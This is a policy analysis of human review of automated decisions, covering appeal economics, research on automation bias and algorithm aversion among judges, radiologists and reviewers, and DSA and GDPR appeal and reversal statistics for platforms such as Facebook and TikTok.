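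This is a serious warning, but it concerns using checks to correct the selected cases. A random sample could still give a sound estimate of the error rate if the reviewers applied the right standard. Ho and Marcus, who also worked on the veterans study, still support quality control. The study proposes combining internal management with outside intervention and oversight by the people affected.

People may also struggle to agree on the right standard. Eder compares content moderation with pollution. Inspectors can measure a factory's carbon emissions objectively, but there is no comparable measure of the harm a platform does to public debate. An audit of a moderation system would depend heavily on who defined a wrong decision, and a government that set the definition could use it to influence what people say.

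### When exceptions cost less than repairs

Even an organisation that knows about a fault may prefer to live with it. Suppose the fault leads to n wrong refusals a year, a share a₁ of these people appeal, and each appeal costs the organisation k to handle. If every appeal succeeds, granting exceptions for T years is cheaper than a repair that costs C as long as

n·a₁·k·T < C

The nurse's lender might wrongly refuse 300 returning emigrants a year. If 60 of them ask for a review and each review costs €80, the reviews cost €24,000 over five years. Buying foreign credit data and testing a new model might cost €60,000, so the lender saves money by leaving the model as it is. If all 300 asked for a review, the reviews would cost €120,000 and fixing the model would be cheaper. The two options cost the same when half of them appeal. Below that rate, the lender spends less by leaving the fault in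 place, because most of the harm falls on people who borrow elsewhere or go without instead of appealing.

This calculation leaves out what the organisation gains or loses from the refusals that stand. If the lender would have earned €300 on each loan, it loses €72,000 in profit every year by refusing the 240 emigrants who never appeal, which is more than the cost of the repair. This loss does not appear in its accounts, because a refused applicant who would have repaid looks the same as one who would have defaulted. A random audit could therefore give a lender a commercial reason to repair its model.

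A benefit office may have the opposite incentive, because it saves money whenever a wrong refusal stands. Penalties can strengthen that incentive. After Michigan introduced its faulty system for detecting unemployment fraud, the state agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million, according to Huq's Psyche essay. Each successful challenge would have reduced that revenue, and the agency had little financial reason to look for other people it had wrongly accused.

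Granting exceptions may also reduce outside pressure on a lender to change its rule. The people who ask for a review are probably the ones most likely to complain to a regulator, talk to a journalist or sue, and they have much less reason to do so once their loans are approved. A lender that wanted to keep its rule could therefore grant exceptions to anyone who complained persistently.

The effect could also be the opposite. Exceptions take up staff time, and a manager who repeatedly approves the same kind of case may demand a change to the model. Much probably depends on which department pays for the reviews. If customer service pays but the risk department controls the model, the people who could fix the fault don't bear the cost.

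Cost affects the quality of reviews too. Lazcoz and de Hert cite a warning by Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia that staff are unlikely to review a decision properly when the effort costs more than the decision seems worth to the organisation. A lender could cut the cost of a review from €80 to €10 by having staff skim the file, but they would miss more wrong refusals. The lender's reversal rate and its spending on exceptions would both fall.

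### Individual rights and control of the whole system

Several scholars have argued from limits like these that the law relies too much on individuals. In *Slave to the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale fear that a right to an explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which people have a remedy on paper but lack the time, money and expertise to use it. Even a determined person has little influence over a model trained on many thousands of cases, since removing one person's data would hardly change it. Edwards and Veale see more promise in impact assessments, certification and privacy protections that developers build in from the start. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they accept that individual rights can be useful. But they say that in privacy law these rights have placed an unreasonable burden on the average person, an objection that also applies to human review on request.

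Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that the speed and scale of online speech make it a mistake to treat moderation as a long series of individual judgements. Giving users ever more rights of appeal, she says, produces "accountability theatre", because the choices that matter most happen before any single case arises. Reviewing an early draft in the legal journal Jotwell, Ari Waldman notes that a moderator can restore a post without fixing the poor training or design that led to its removal. Eder adds that many important choices, such as how a platform arranges its newsfeed, never take the form of a decision against a particular user. The DSA lets users contest removals and other decisions, such as showing a post to fewer people, but nobody can appeal the design of the newsfeed itself.

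Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies that Douek presents a false choice, because individual decisions are part of the system and an approach that claims to look at the whole cannot dismiss them. Klonick also worries that Douek's argument could undo procedural protections that users won only after long campaigns, and would give a government agency power over the least visible parts of online speech. Klonick seems right that appeals belong in any account of the system, because they contain information that an audit of files would miss. But this doesn't answer the point about selection, because a platform could handle every appeal perfectly and still not know how many wrong removals users never appealed. Douek later found that individual cases can have wider effects. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) credits the board, which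 rules on selected cases from Facebook and Instagram, with meaningful reforms to Meta's moderation.

Margot Kaminski's *Binary Governance* (2019) argues for combining individual rights, which protect people's dignity and let them demand a justification, with regulation of the whole system, which is better at reducing error and bias. Kaminski thinks the GDPR already combines the two, though they sometimes conflict. Her later paper with Malgieri, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2019), describes individual rights as making a system understandable to the person who invokes them, and systemic rules as bringing in expertise and oversight.

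Lazcoz and de Hert try to join the two within Article 22. They argue that human intervention should count as part of accountability, the GDPR principle that a controller must comply with the rules and be able to prove it. On this view, the nurse's lender would have to show that its reviewers improve decisions in general. It couldn't show this from one file, so it would need to examine many reviews together and include the results in its data protection impact assessment, the study of risks that the GDPR requires. If the assessment found that people who were supposed to take part in the original decisions were merely confirming the software's output, the lender would have to change the arrangement or rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22.

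This proposal would produce much of the evidence that appeals alone can't provide, particularly if the assessment included a random sample of uncontested refusals. Its weakness, which Lazcoz and de Hert acknowledge, is that organisations mostly carry out these assessments themselves. A lender that saves money by granting exceptions would therefore decide how thoroughly to look for people who never asked for one.

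## Whether human reviewers catch wrong decisions

The model of appeals used assumed rates for how often reviewers reverse the refusals they see: 80 per cent for wrong refusals (d) and 10 per cent for right ones (f). Real figures are scarce, because most research on people who check software's decisions concerns routine oversight, where nobody has complained.

Automation bias can lead people who check software to accept wrong outputs, which lowers d in the model. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, can lead them to change correct outputs, which raises f.

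### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to play the part of applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

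Of these professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told everyone who saw grades how the model worked, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often, but neither very closely. Even when one applicant had a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The advice still affected their choices. Professionals who decided without a model's advice tended to favour women and Germans. Those who saw the fair model's grades still favoured Germans but not women, while those who saw the generic model's grades discriminated against both women and Italians.

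Most participants would have earned more by following either model every time, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the participants' behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Such scepticism does not necessarily neutralise a biased system. The professionals ignored much of the advice, but it still influenced them slightly, and over several thousand choices that was enough to turn a preference for women into one for men. In a summary of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

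Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found a much stronger influence. They asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations, with four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Four of the five were equally qualified men, two of them white and two from one other racial group. Participants chose both groups at the same rate when they had no advice or neutral advice. When a simulated AI system favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90 per cent of cases. Wilson says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the system's biases unless these were obvious.

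A reviewer with one rejected candidate's file would probably have found nothing wrong. The qualified candidates' CVs were about equally good, so almost any choice among them was defensible, and the bias appeared only in the pattern across many choices. The similarity of the CVs may also explain part of the difference from the Commission's experiment, where applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had preferences about all three.

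### When the advice is plainly wrong

Medical experiments give a better idea of d because there is usually a right answer to compare with. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions labelled as AI-generated. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. If we treat accuracy on the wrong suggestions as an estimate of d, even the very experienced radiologists were well below the 80 per cent in the model.

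A newer experiment with pathologists seems more reassuring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias in about 7 per cent of assessments. The pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, their revised estimate crossed a 25 per cent threshold to the system's side. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38.

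However, the two experiments measure different things. The 7 per cent is 38 of all 560 assessments, including those where the system was right, so it doesn't show what share of the system's mistakes the pathologists accepted. The pathologists had also given their own estimates before seeing the advice, which probably made them harder to sway. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

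People defer to advice from humans as well as from machines. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which the same 2026 paper on medical imaging describes, all the advice came from humans, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate under either label. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They were less likely to correct a mistake if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An underwriter who can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a page to reverse it faces a similar temptation to let it stand.

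People also seem to check less carefully when a system is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore reduce d. Suppose a lender reduces the share of its refusals that are wrong from 10 to 2 per cent, but its staff check less carefully as a result, so that d falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The share of refusals that are wrong and go uncorrected still falls, from 2 to 1.2 per cent, but an applicant who is wrongly refused is less likely to have the mistake corrected.

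Training might help reviewers catch wrong decisions. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target-identification task, followed by advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets showed less automation bias and less algorithm aversion than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets had studied both warfare and AI, but they also differed from the public in other ways, and the researchers do not claim to have proved that training made the difference.

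### Checking a language model's work

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of people working with a language model. When a debt buyer sues someone who does not respond, a court can grant a default judgment, so the debt buyer wins without a contest. Court staff should first check the claim against a list of legal requirements, such as proof that the debt buyer owns the debt. The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that assesses each requirement and quotes the relevant passages from the case file.

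In one experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to work with or without an automated assistant that made recommendations. They had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Averaged across the requirements they assessed, students with the assistant were correct about 5.3 percentage points more often, and they took about a quarter less time. They sometimes accepted wrong recommendations and made mistakes that unaided students would have avoided, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

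This differs from the usual result. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone. In the default-judgment study, the assistant alone did better than the unaided students on all seven requirements, yet the students who used it did better than the assistant on six. The margins over the assistant were small and may be due to chance. If they are real, the quotations are a plausible reason, because students can check a quoted payment date much faster than they can find it in a 55-page file.

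The study also gives values for d and f. In 204 case reviews per group, 11 cases had a defect serious enough to rule out a default judgment. Unaided students caught 73 per cent of these and wrongly rejected 18 per cent of the sound cases. Students using the assistant caught 82 per cent and wrongly rejected 9 per cent.

Even so, these rates produce more mistakes than approving everything. Someone who approved all 204 cases would have been wrong 11 times, compared with nearly 40 times for the unaided students and about 20 for those with the assistant. Review fails the test for reducing total mistakes here because serious defects are rare and even a small f applies to almost 200 sound cases. Review is still worth having if wrongly approving a judgment is much worse than wrongly rejecting one. That may well be true, since a debt buyer can often correct its papers and try again, while the person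 it sued may lose part of their wages.

### Evidence from real decisions

Lawmakers and judges have often assumed that human discretion makes up for a system's faults. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin, which both accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies could then make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty systems. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it and show that any planned oversight works.

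Later field studies have found less deference than this might suggest. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the first randomised field trial of a pretrial risk score, with 1,891 cases. The score estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence before trial. Judges who saw it followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had not seen it. The review finds little sign that judges rely on such scores too much. In Virginia, the influence of such scores on sentencing declined over time.

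*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective American university. Two equally accurate models scored 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10 and gave 14,305 of them different scores. For each applicant, admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Where the scores differed, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

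That result is a little less reassuring than it looks. The university admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants, and the margin of error allows for a true effect of up to about 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether the officers gave the score little weight or used it but discounted small differences. The university had presented the score as a rough guide, and the officers also had essays and letters of recommendation to read.

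How an organisation presents an output probably matters a great deal. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. These results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation partly shields judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed a recommendation can point to it, but one who ignored it has to take the blame alone. An underwriter who approves someone below the cut-off is in much the same position as the judge who ignored the recommendation if the borrower defaults.

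### What an override rate can show

Official records often contain only the rate at which staff depart from a system's output. Polish job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. According to Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, clerks changed the profile in less than 1 per cent of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with it about 3 per cent of the time.

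A low override rate may mean that staff rubber-stamp the software's decisions, as critics argue, or that the software is rarely wrong. Because staff see every output, the formula for a random audit applies. The override rate is e·d + (1 − e)·f, where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of wrong outputs that staff override, and f is the share of correct outputs that they override. Suppose two offices each process 10,000 cases and override 1 per cent of them, 90 correctly and 10 by mistake. If the software was wrong 100 times in the first office and 2,000 times in the second, staff missed 10 errors in the first and 1,910 in the second.

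To tell the offices apart, someone would have to audit the outputs that staff accepted. Other evidence can suggest that staff deferred to the system, but can't prove it. In Poland, clerks had little time for each case, and Panoptykon reported that some feared their supervisors' reaction if they changed a profile. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives fear of the consequences as a general reason why staff do not intervene in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated if staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations. That would put the burden of proof on the organisation, much as the Amsterdam court did with Uber.

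A high override rate isn't reassuring either. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that bail judges in one American city detained 12 per cent of the defendants whom an algorithm would have released, and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained. Most of these judges would have done better to follow the algorithm.

### Facts the system never had

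Most of these experiments test whether people notice that an output doesn't fit the information in front of them. That ability is enough to catch many processing errors. But in a misfit case like the nurse's, the file is accurate, and the reviewer has to recognise the importance of a fact the model never had. Only some of the studies could test this.

| Study | Did people have facts the system lacked? | Could researchers tell whether they used them well? |
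|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues, hiring and lending | No, both had the same data on applicants | No |
| Wilson and colleagues, CV screening | No, the simulated system drew on the same CVs | No |
| Worledge and colleagues, default judgments | No, both used the case file | No |
| Lee and colleagues, college admissions | Yes, including essays and letters | No, admissions have no agreed right answer |
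| De-Arteaga and colleagues, child welfare | Yes, including what callers said | Partly, because some scores were wrong |
| Angelova and colleagues, bail | Yes, including details of the charge | Yes, from defendants' later conduct |

Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. Staff could notice that a score did not match the caller's account and other records, even if they did not know about the fault.

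Later work partly supports this. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the research, Cheng and colleagues found that staff in the same county also reduced the gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The gap was 9 per cent, but would have been 20 per cent if staff had followed the algorithm alone. In a different setting, Sele and Chugunova found that people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, the opposite of De-Arteaga's finding. Kentucky judges increased racial disparities when they overrode recommendations, because they set harsher bail conditions than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

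HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The bail study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), tests that kind of claim most directly. It examines whether judges improved on a risk score by using information the score left out. As with refused borrowers, nobody finds out how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

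The researchers could get around this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more defendants than others. Outcomes under the lenient judges indicated how the defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The researchers could then estimate how often defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, and compare this with each judge's results. They held the release rate constant so that a judge could not look better simply by detaining more people.

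On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Good and bad judges used the algorithm's inputs in very similar ways but differed in how they used other information. Angelova and colleagues built a second model that predicted each judge's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The good judges did better than their models, so the extra information must have helped them. The bad judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that the extra information mostly added noise. These weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which are a poor guide to risk, and too little to aggravating factors that predict it well. They also detained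 more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

People can recognise misfit cases, but most of the judges in this study were bad at it. The out-of-state address is a worrying detail for the nurse, because a reviewer like the weaker judges might hold her move against her. She needs a reviewer who sees her eight years abroad as a reason to look for a foreign repayment record.

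### When the person affected has objected

It is doubtful how far these findings apply to human review on request, because the claimant raises an objection and often provides new evidence. The radiologists had to notice by themselves that one suggestion in a series was wrong, whereas a reviewer knows which decision is disputed and why.

This should make wrong decisions easier to catch, but, as Huq points out, people whom the software rightly refused will object too. The reviewer has the same problem as the bail judges, who had plenty of extra information and mostly used it badly. Reviewers may also feel pressure to uphold a refusal, because reversing it tells a colleague or an employer that they made a mistake. Routine oversight lacks this pressure, since an underwriter who overrides a score before the decision doesn't embarrass anyone.

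The default-judgment study gives one example of what can happen when nobody objects. Only 6 per cent of people sued for debt in Los Angeles respond. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for default judgment there and found serious defects in six, but the court had rejected none of the 92. The law students did much better with similar files. The missing defendants can't explain all of that difference, because the students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while court staff spend about four.

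*Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) comes closer to review on request, analysing 27 appeals from an e-commerce company. Reviewers decided 19 in the appellant's favour, taking an average of 4.9 investigative steps in those cases and 2.0 in the others. This fits the idea that overturning a decision takes investigation that a reviewer who skims the file will not do. But the sample is very small, and reviewers may have investigated more, or recorded more of what they did, once an appeal looked promising. The analysis also doesn't establish whether the 19 reversals were correct.

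It is hard to find an experiment that compares reviewers who hear from the person affected with reviewers who see only the file. A lender could run one fairly cheaply by taking 400 refusals that applicants had challenged and giving each file to two reviewers, only one of whom would also see the applicant's letter and documents. To learn who was right, the lender would have to lend to some of the applicants whom both reviewers wanted to refuse, and accept a few extra defaults. The results would give separate estimates of d and f with and without the applicant's evidence.

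## How many people appeal and how many decisions are reversed

Most people do not challenge decisions that go against them. People appeal roughly one in ten adverse decisions on Facebook and in the privately run part of Medicare, the American public health insurance that mainly covers older people. The share of appeals that succeed varies far more, from under 10 per cent on YouTube to over 90 per cent at the online retailer SHEIN.

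### Who knows about the right

In April 2025 the research firm Invior surveyed Dutch adults for the country's data protection authority, the AP, which published the results a year later. According to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026), Invior invited 10,000 members of its online citizens' panel, and 1,480 completed the questionnaire. When shown a list of rights, 37 per cent of respondents did not know they had a right to human involvement in automated decisions, compared with 11 per cent who did not know they could ask what an organisation does with their data and 19 per cent who did not know they could have it corrected or deleted.

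Actual awareness is probably lower than 63 per cent. Invior's list included an invented right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37 per cent believed they had it, so some respondents evidently accepted whatever sounded plausible. The 15 per cent who answered the invitation may also care more about the subject than those who ignored it. Invior then held focus groups with 21 people, who thought the right important but had not known they could use it.

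People also have to suspect that software played a part. In one scenario, someone visited websites for party supplies and then saw advertisements for them everywhere, and 87 per cent of respondents thought an algorithm was probably responsible. Only 39 per cent thought so about repeated job rejections, and 36 per cent about a housing applicant who was never invited to a viewing. The housing scenario came from the real case of a man called Jason, who used his right of access to ask for his data and discovered that software had excluded him in the first selection round because it had miscalculated his income. A reviewer could easily have corrected the error, but Jason had no reason to ask for a review until he saw his data.

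Nineteen per cent of respondents said an organisation had made an adverse decision about them that it could not explain, such as refusing a loan or blocking an account, though the question did not distinguish automated decisions from human ones. Of these respondents, 44 per cent complained to the organisation, 5 per cent contacted the AP, and 39 per cent made no complaint. The most common reasons for not complaining were not knowing that they could (31 per cent) and not knowing where or how to do it (27 per cent). Fewer thought the matter too minor (20 per cent) or saw no point (18 per cent). Focus group members said they would not know where to start and doubted that anyone would believe them. They wanted a single place to report problems, where they could see that somebody acted on the reports.

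The 44 per cent is far above the appeal rates on Facebook and in Medicare. People probably remember the decisions that upset them and forget the rest, and a complaint need not be a request for review. An older AP survey suggests that people formally use their privacy rights much less often. According to Computable's *Burger wantrouwt privacy techbedrijven* (2019), only 12 per cent of respondents had ever used one. The others did not know how, found it too much trouble or did not think it important enough.

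### Why the figures come from platforms and insurers

It is hard to find public figures on how many people request human intervention under Article 22(3) of the GDPR and how many of them succeed. The requests go to the lender or employer that made the decision, and the GDPR does not oblige it to publish how many it receives. A data protection authority normally hears about a request only if it leads to a complaint. Complaint totals cover all of data protection law, so they do not show how many people wanted a human to reconsider an automated decision. For example, the Dutch authority (AP) received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, of which 5,077 were formal complaints, according to Linklaters' *Dutch data protection authority complaints report 2025*.

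Online platforms and American health insurers do have to publish appeal figures, the platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA). These figures are an imperfect guide to lenders, which may well have lower appeal rates because appealing takes more work. A user can usually contest the removal of a post from within the app, and a doctor's office may handle an insurance appeal for the patient, but the nurse has to write her own letter to the lender and find her own evidence.

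### Complaints to the platforms

By February 2026, users in the EU had appealed about 165 million content moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms had reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of platforms' decisions enforced their own terms and conditions, not the law.

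The Commission's total does not include decisions that nobody appealed. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the number of removals as well as appeals for the first half of 2025. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other non-commercial items in the EU, 81 per cent of them automatically. Users contested 2.25 million removals, or about 9.5 per cent. Facebook restored about 786,000 items, which is 35 per cent of the contested removals and 3.3 per cent of all removals. These percentages are approximate because some complaints concerned removals from before January.

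The rates differ a great deal from one rule to another:

| Reason for removal | Removed automatically | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Share of removals undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 99% | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18% | 16% | 2.8% |
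| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| All removals | 81% | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Appeals undid the same share of Facebook's cybersecurity removals as of its hateful conduct removals. The share of appeals that succeeded was about eight times as high for cybersecurity, but users hardly ever contested those removals. Perhaps most of them were right and the affected users knew it, or perhaps many honest users did not bother to appeal, so the reversal rate alone does not show how accurate the cybersecurity filter is.

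The three categories with the most automation also have the highest reversal rates in the table. This does not necessarily mean that software makes more mistakes than human moderators, because the categories differ in other ways. For example, it is usually easier to see that a photo shows no nudity than to decide whether a joke amounts to bullying, so reviewers may be readier to reverse a nudity removal.

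Facebook also closed 108.7 million accounts, 97 per cent of them automatically. Users contested 3.5 per cent of the closures, and Facebook restored about 860,000 accounts, less than 1 per cent of those it had closed. Nearly all the closures were for what Meta calls "account integrity". Many of these accounts were probably fake, with no legitimate user to appeal, so the low appeal rate is not alarming in itself. But a real user whose account is closed by mistake cannot use Facebook at all while waiting for the outcome of an appeal.

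Meta says it assigns staff to complaint handling, but it doesn't say that a person decides every complaint. The DSA rules out only fully automated decisions on complaints. Across Facebook and Instagram, the median complaint took 0.9 hours to decide, which is enough time for someone to look at a single photo properly but leaves little for investigation. Across the industry, auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation duties than on any others, and complaint handling was among the worst, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*.

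It also matters whether users can add information when they appeal. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's provisional view that Meta's appeal process makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree or to send supporting evidence. Meta denies breaking the law and says it has changed its appeals tools. If the Commission is right, few of Facebook's reversals can have relied on facts that only the user knew. Most would have come from reviewing the same post again, which is closer to routine oversight than to the hearing the nurse needs.

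### Why platforms' reversal rates differ

Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compares the largest services in the second half of 2025. Those that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed the original decision in 39 per cent of them. The reversal rate was 9.6 per cent at YouTube, 12 per cent at Snapchat, 46 per cent at TikTok, 67 per cent at Amazon and 94 per cent at SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

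Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in the DSA to an error rate that platforms give themselves. TikTok's figures are a reason for caution about that idea. The trade publication Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok acted on 93.8 per cent of violating content in the same period without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6 per cent of these automated decisions. Those checks imply that only 2.4 per cent were wrong, yet 46 per cent of complaints succeeded.

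The model of who appeals could explain the difference between the two figures. Assuming the reviewers made no mistakes, users whom TikTok had treated wrongly would have to have been about 35 times as likely to complain as those it had treated correctly. That is possible, since people often know whether they have broken a rule. But the reviewers may also have been lenient, or the later checks may have missed errors. The calculation is also rough because users can complain about human decisions as well as automated ones.

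TikTok could have people review every complaint it receives in the EU, but each review would have to be short. According to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026), the company had 3,738 moderators for the region in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and used software for 94.1 per cent of its roughly 104 million removals. In the second half of 2025, when it had slightly fewer moderators, it decided 15.4 million complaints. If people had decided them all, each moderator would have handled about 32 every working day, on top of their other work.

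YouTube's low reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same half-year, far more than any other service in Maynard's data. Many hopeless complaints would lower the reversal rate without making YouTube's moderation any better. But a platform that rejects complaints too readily will also classify more of them as unfounded.

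Platforms also differ in what they count. *Report Appeals*, published by Automattic, the owner of the blogging site Tumblr, lists 161 appeals against the company's decisions on users' reports. The company approved none, rejected two and classified the other 159 as invalid. Comparing Tumblr with another platform therefore requires knowing whether the other platform counts invalid appeals.

### When an outside body reviews the decision

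Very few users take a dispute to one of the certified outside bodies. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided themselves. Hughes (2026) recalls in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that when the first of these bodies opened in 2024, most people in the EU did not know they existed. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms.

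According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and could accept about 12,400 of them. It issued 10,285 decisions. Staff saw the content in 2,907 of these cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714, or 59 per cent. The other 7,378 were default decisions, in which staff did not see the content and so did not judge whether the platform was right.

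The centre's reversal rate would be 88 per cent if default decisions were counted as reversals. Maynard's figure of 85.5 per cent for all out-of-court bodies in the second half of 2025 may include defaults in this way, so it does not necessarily show that platforms are nearly always wrong in the cases that go furthest. The European Commission gives a much lower figure for the first half of that year, 52 per cent of closed cases.

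The 59 per cent figure mostly reflects disputes about other people's posts. In nearly three-quarters of the cases that the centre could examine, someone wanted a platform to remove content it had left up, and the centre sided with them 63 per cent of the time. When users wanted their own removed content back, it sided with them in 52 per cent of about 590 cases. For suspended accounts, the figure was 35 per cent of fewer than 150 cases. Across the examined cases of both these types, people trying to recover their own content or account won just under half the time.

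A few organisations also strongly influenced the result. Three groups that campaign against hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the cases the centre examined and won 68 per cent of them. The centre notes that many such groups are collecting examples to document a pattern, so their cases are not a random sample. Without these groups' cases, the overall figure would be roughly 54 per cent.

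Platforms rarely reverse a decision to leave up a post when they review the complaint themselves. In the first half of 2025, people complained 1.94 million times that Facebook had left up a post or other item they had reported, and Facebook removed it in 10 per cent of cases. The centre disagreed with Facebook in 55 per cent of the roughly 600 decisions of this kind that it examined. An independent reviewer may be more willing to find fault, but the centre also sees a small and unusual selection of disputes. The two rates alone can't show how much each factor matters. To find out, the centre would have to review a random sample of the complaints Facebook rejected.

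The system works worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 of the eligible disputes concerned them, but platforms sent the relevant content in less than 3 per cent of these cases. The centre says that some platforms claim they cannot find the content, or send something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Every week it hears from frustrated users who have formally won, although nobody has examined their case, and who may still be locked out.

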